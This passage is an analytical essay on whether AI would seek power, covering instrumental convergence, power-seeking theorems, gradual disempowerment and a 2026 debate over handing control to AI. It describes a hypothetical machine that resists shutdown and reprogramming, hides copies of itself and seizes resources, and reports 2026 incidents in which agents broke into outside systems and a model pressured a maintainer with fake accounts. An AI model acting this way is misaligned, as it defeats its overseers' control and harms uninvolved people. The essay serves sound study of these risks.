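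In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. This is a good reason to expect machines to become capable in many fields at once, but it doesn't address Pinker's other point, about whether they would want power.

### One harmless goal

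The usual answer to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine might seek power without wanting it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources.

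Suppose a botanical garden gives a very capable machine a single goal, to keep a collection of rare orchids alive for twenty years. The machine controls the heating and watering, has a budget and can send emails. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off, which would kill the orchids, so they have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. If the machine can cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent, perhaps by hiding a copy of itself on another computer, their chance rises to 82 per cent.

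A new director might decide to reprogram a machine built to keep orchids alive so that it grows tomatoes instead. The machine would have reason to prevent this, since it would be as bad for the orchids as switching the machine off. It would also have reason to seek money for a spare generator and to research fungal diseases, which would save some of the plants. If the orchids and the nearby village needed the same water in a drought, the machine would have reason to take it without disliking the villagers. It would have these reasons even though no engineer had given it a desire to survive or to rule. Russell argues more generally that a machine would avoid being switched off because it could not achieve its objective afterwards.

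Pinker replies that a machine so obsessed with one goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would put it in charge of anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that it could understand them and still not count them as problems. Factory farmers, for example, know that hens would rather not live in cages but cage them anyway. Russell's answer relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will not start avoiding addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

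The orchid story also leaves out the consequences of a failed takeover. Suppose the orchids have a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the machine cooperates with the staff. If it tries to seize control of the garden and succeeds, they are certain to survive. If it fails, the staff switch it off and the orchids die. The machine should then rebel only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. A weak machine would cooperate for this reason alone, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a much stronger machine with the same goal would do.

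The argument also depends on how long a machine's goal lasts. A machine that only has to water the orchids today gains almost nothing from a hidden copy of itself or a spare generator. The argument therefore applies mainly to machines with the large, long-term goals that Ngo describes. He was least confident of that part of his case, but companies have an obvious reason to build such machines, because customers would rather delegate a year-long project than many separate tasks.

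### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there on average, across the different goals it might have:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's situation and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from then on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average covers all the reward functions under consideration, and the fraction at the front converts a total over time into a typical reward per step.

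For example, suppose a machine is in a corridor with two doors. One leads to an off switch, and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, any of which the machine can stay in for ever. If each of the four endings gets a random score between 0 and 1, the off switch averages 0.5 and the best of the three rooms averages 0.75, so the machine has more power in the hall. The off switch scores highest only a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the possible goals make it best to avoid the switch, at least for a machine that cares mostly about the long run. With 99 rooms, 99 per cent of the possible goals would.

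The theorem does not depend on random scores. If a goal makes the off switch the best ending, swapping the switch's score with that of one of the rooms produces a goal that makes staying on best. Goals that favour staying on must therefore be at least as common as goals that favour the switch. Turner and colleagues prove that similar counting works in any environment with the right symmetries, in which one choice keeps more options open than another.

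The theorem does not account for how machines get their goals. Developers do not choose goals at random. They train models, and training selects a tiny and unusual part of what is possible. For example, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet trained language models write in sentences. Training could similarly produce machines that accept being switched off. The theorem also describes agents that pursue their goals perfectly, which no trained model does.

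In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices a machine would tend to make if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that even if a machine's desires are random, the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

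Thorstad, who also criticised the singularity hypothesis, raises a different objection in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He argues that a tendency to keep options open falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity. For example, a student may put off choosing a career to keep her options open without trying to gain power over anyone else.

These criticisms refute the claim that nearly any goal would lead a machine to try to seize power, but they are less reassuring about the machines that companies want to build. Many random desires require no resources, but a company will train a machine to finish projects, and most projects go better with more money, time and access. The argument therefore depends on what training produces, which cannot be determined from the theorems.

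Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, think training is very likely to produce the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, though they believe governments could prevent this. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful. He argues that a machine with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On his view, it would be enough if the machine reliably refused to seize power when it had the chance, even if it did not have every human value. This is hard to test, because nobody can safely give a machine a real chance to take over the world and see what it does.

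### What models did in 2026

Models that exceeded their limits in 2026 give some evidence of what training produces. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

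Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly with the task. Anthropic, which was assessing its own models, found no sign that they had tried to conceal their actions in these four cases.

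A machine can be dangerously reckless in pursuing a task without seeking power. A machine seeking power would acquire access and resources that its task did not require, keep them after the task was over, and try to stop people from taking them back. None of this behavior appeared in Anthropic's four cases, and the OpenAI agents seem to have been pursuing good test results.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate, more troubling case in October. During one of its tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less.

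The model still did this to complete a task. But its behaviour counts against Pinker and Brooks's hope that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand people well enough to be safe, since the model could recognise the harm and caused it anyway. The behaviour fits the first steps of the orchid story, in which a machine uses means that nobody approved, but it gives no evidence about the later steps.

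Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a website for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. He thinks the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. He is right that better computer security would prevent many such breaches. But if a company cannot contain its models during a test today, people have little reason to trust it with much more capable ones.

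### People equipped with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that people can stay in charge. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates intelligence from power, which they take to be the ability to change one's environment. A machine may be extremely capable but have little power if nobody connects it to anything important. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise their work before they can benefit much from a new technology.

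Narayanan and Kapoor think people would control AI with fairly ordinary methods, by giving each system only the access its job requires, monitoring what it does and building in ways to stop it. More and more human work would consist of this kind of supervision. They also think a company would be unlikely to put a machine in a position to destroy the world to make paperclips. The company would try the machine on small jobs first, and would never give it a bigger one if it misunderstood its instructions.

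They also doubt that machines could greatly outdo trained people at forecasting politics or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the comparison with gorillas is misleading, because a rogue machine would face people who had machines of their own rather than unaided humans.

The best reply is that people may not be able to rely on the machines on their side. If one company trains both the system that does the work and the system that monitors it, both may have the same faults. People may also come to contribute very little. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but programs then improved so much that human advice was no longer useful.

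Competition also gives firms a reason to reduce human oversight, because a firm that makes its AI system wait for a human signature on every payment will be slower than a rival that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people could keep control with methods that already exist. But people may not choose to do so, and the safeguards in the 2026 tests failed partly because people had set them up wrongly.

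### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any machine trying to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of his people content. If machines do more of this work, institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

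People could lose control to machines through steps that are each sensible. A hospital might let an AI system decide which patients to treat first because it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors do. Ten years later, no doctor there would have enough practice to tell when the system is wrong. A ministry might use AI to draft its rules, and the companies that must follow them might use AI to read them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to worsen losses in others. For example, people with less economic power would find it harder to influence the laws that might protect their income.

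The Frankish kings had lost power in this way long before Pippin took their throne. For generations they kept the title and the ceremonies while the mayors of the palace ran the kingdom.

Most pensioners have stopped working, yet they remain powerful because they can vote and own property. If the law gave everyone a share in what machines produced, people might likewise keep their influence without being needed. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and they rely on courts and police staffed by other people. No society has tried to protect the rights of a whole population whose work nobody needs.

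This route avoids the objections that Pinker and LeCun raise, because it does not require machines to have a will to power or even long-term goals. It is also harder to notice. Castro reports that Harari told an interviewer his greatest fear was a world in which all humans "have no idea what is happening anymore". There would still be clouds, trees and cats, but nobody would understand finance or politics.

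### The argument over a handover

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand over control to AI. The idea was already familiar in the industry. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a researcher at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Others do prefer it. By Teslo's account, Alexander would rather let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people were first convinced that its goals fully matched theirs.

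Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says there is a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus.

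After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, 2026). He found it hard to imagine people controlling a machine 1,000 times more capable than themselves in every field, or one that improved itself without limits. He wanted the industry to leave its "default path". Kanchwala points out in *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* (2026) that Wang did not say whether Meta was also on that path.

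*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills linked this view to remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that there will be many decisions people should keep, even if they make them less well. Supporters of a handover argue, for example, that once driverless cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes little sense for people to go on driving.

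Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Sam Altman, who had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", runs a company that sells much the same kind of automation as Anthropic.

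Some critics did not accept Amodei's denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful in clear cases. Someone who lets a car drive still chooses where it goes, but someone who lets a machine govern gives up that choice too. The distinction is less useful against gradual disempowerment, because most of governing consists of tasks. If an AI system drafts a town's budget, answers residents' letters, inspects its buildings and advises its councillors how to vote, it governs much of the town, even though each job looked like a task when the council assigned it. This is as much a problem for Altman and Wang as for Amodei.

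None of them has explained how people would stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the only way to avoid a handover, or something at least as bad, is not to build superintelligent machines. That is too pessimistic if Carlsmith is right and machines can be made to follow instructions reliably. Even then, somebody would have to decide whose instructions they followed.

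### What might happen to people

Human dominance has had very different results for different animals, so the analogy does not predict a single fate for humans.

Extinction is the worst outcome, and it can happen without malice, as it did to the mammoths, whose hunters wanted meat. Bensinger and colleagues expect humans to go extinct too. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander has put the probability between one in five and one in three. Such estimates are personal judgements, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

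Machines might instead confine people to part of the world, as zoos and reserves confine animals. People there might live as they liked but have no say in what happened outside, and they could lose the land if the machines found a better use for it.

Machines might also use people, as Butler expected, but that would keep people alive only while the machines needed their work. The United States had more than 20 million working horses and mules around 1920. Tractors and lorries replaced them, and by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules were left.

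Humans treat most wild animals with something like neglect. Hares, for example, live undisturbed until someone decides to build a car park on their land. If machines treated people this way, human life might continue much as before for a long time, and then get worse for reasons that had nothing to do with humans.

The kindest possibility is that machines would protect people, as people protect mountain gorillas. Mills reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors". Many Labradors live comfortably, but their owners decide where they live, what they eat and whether they breed.
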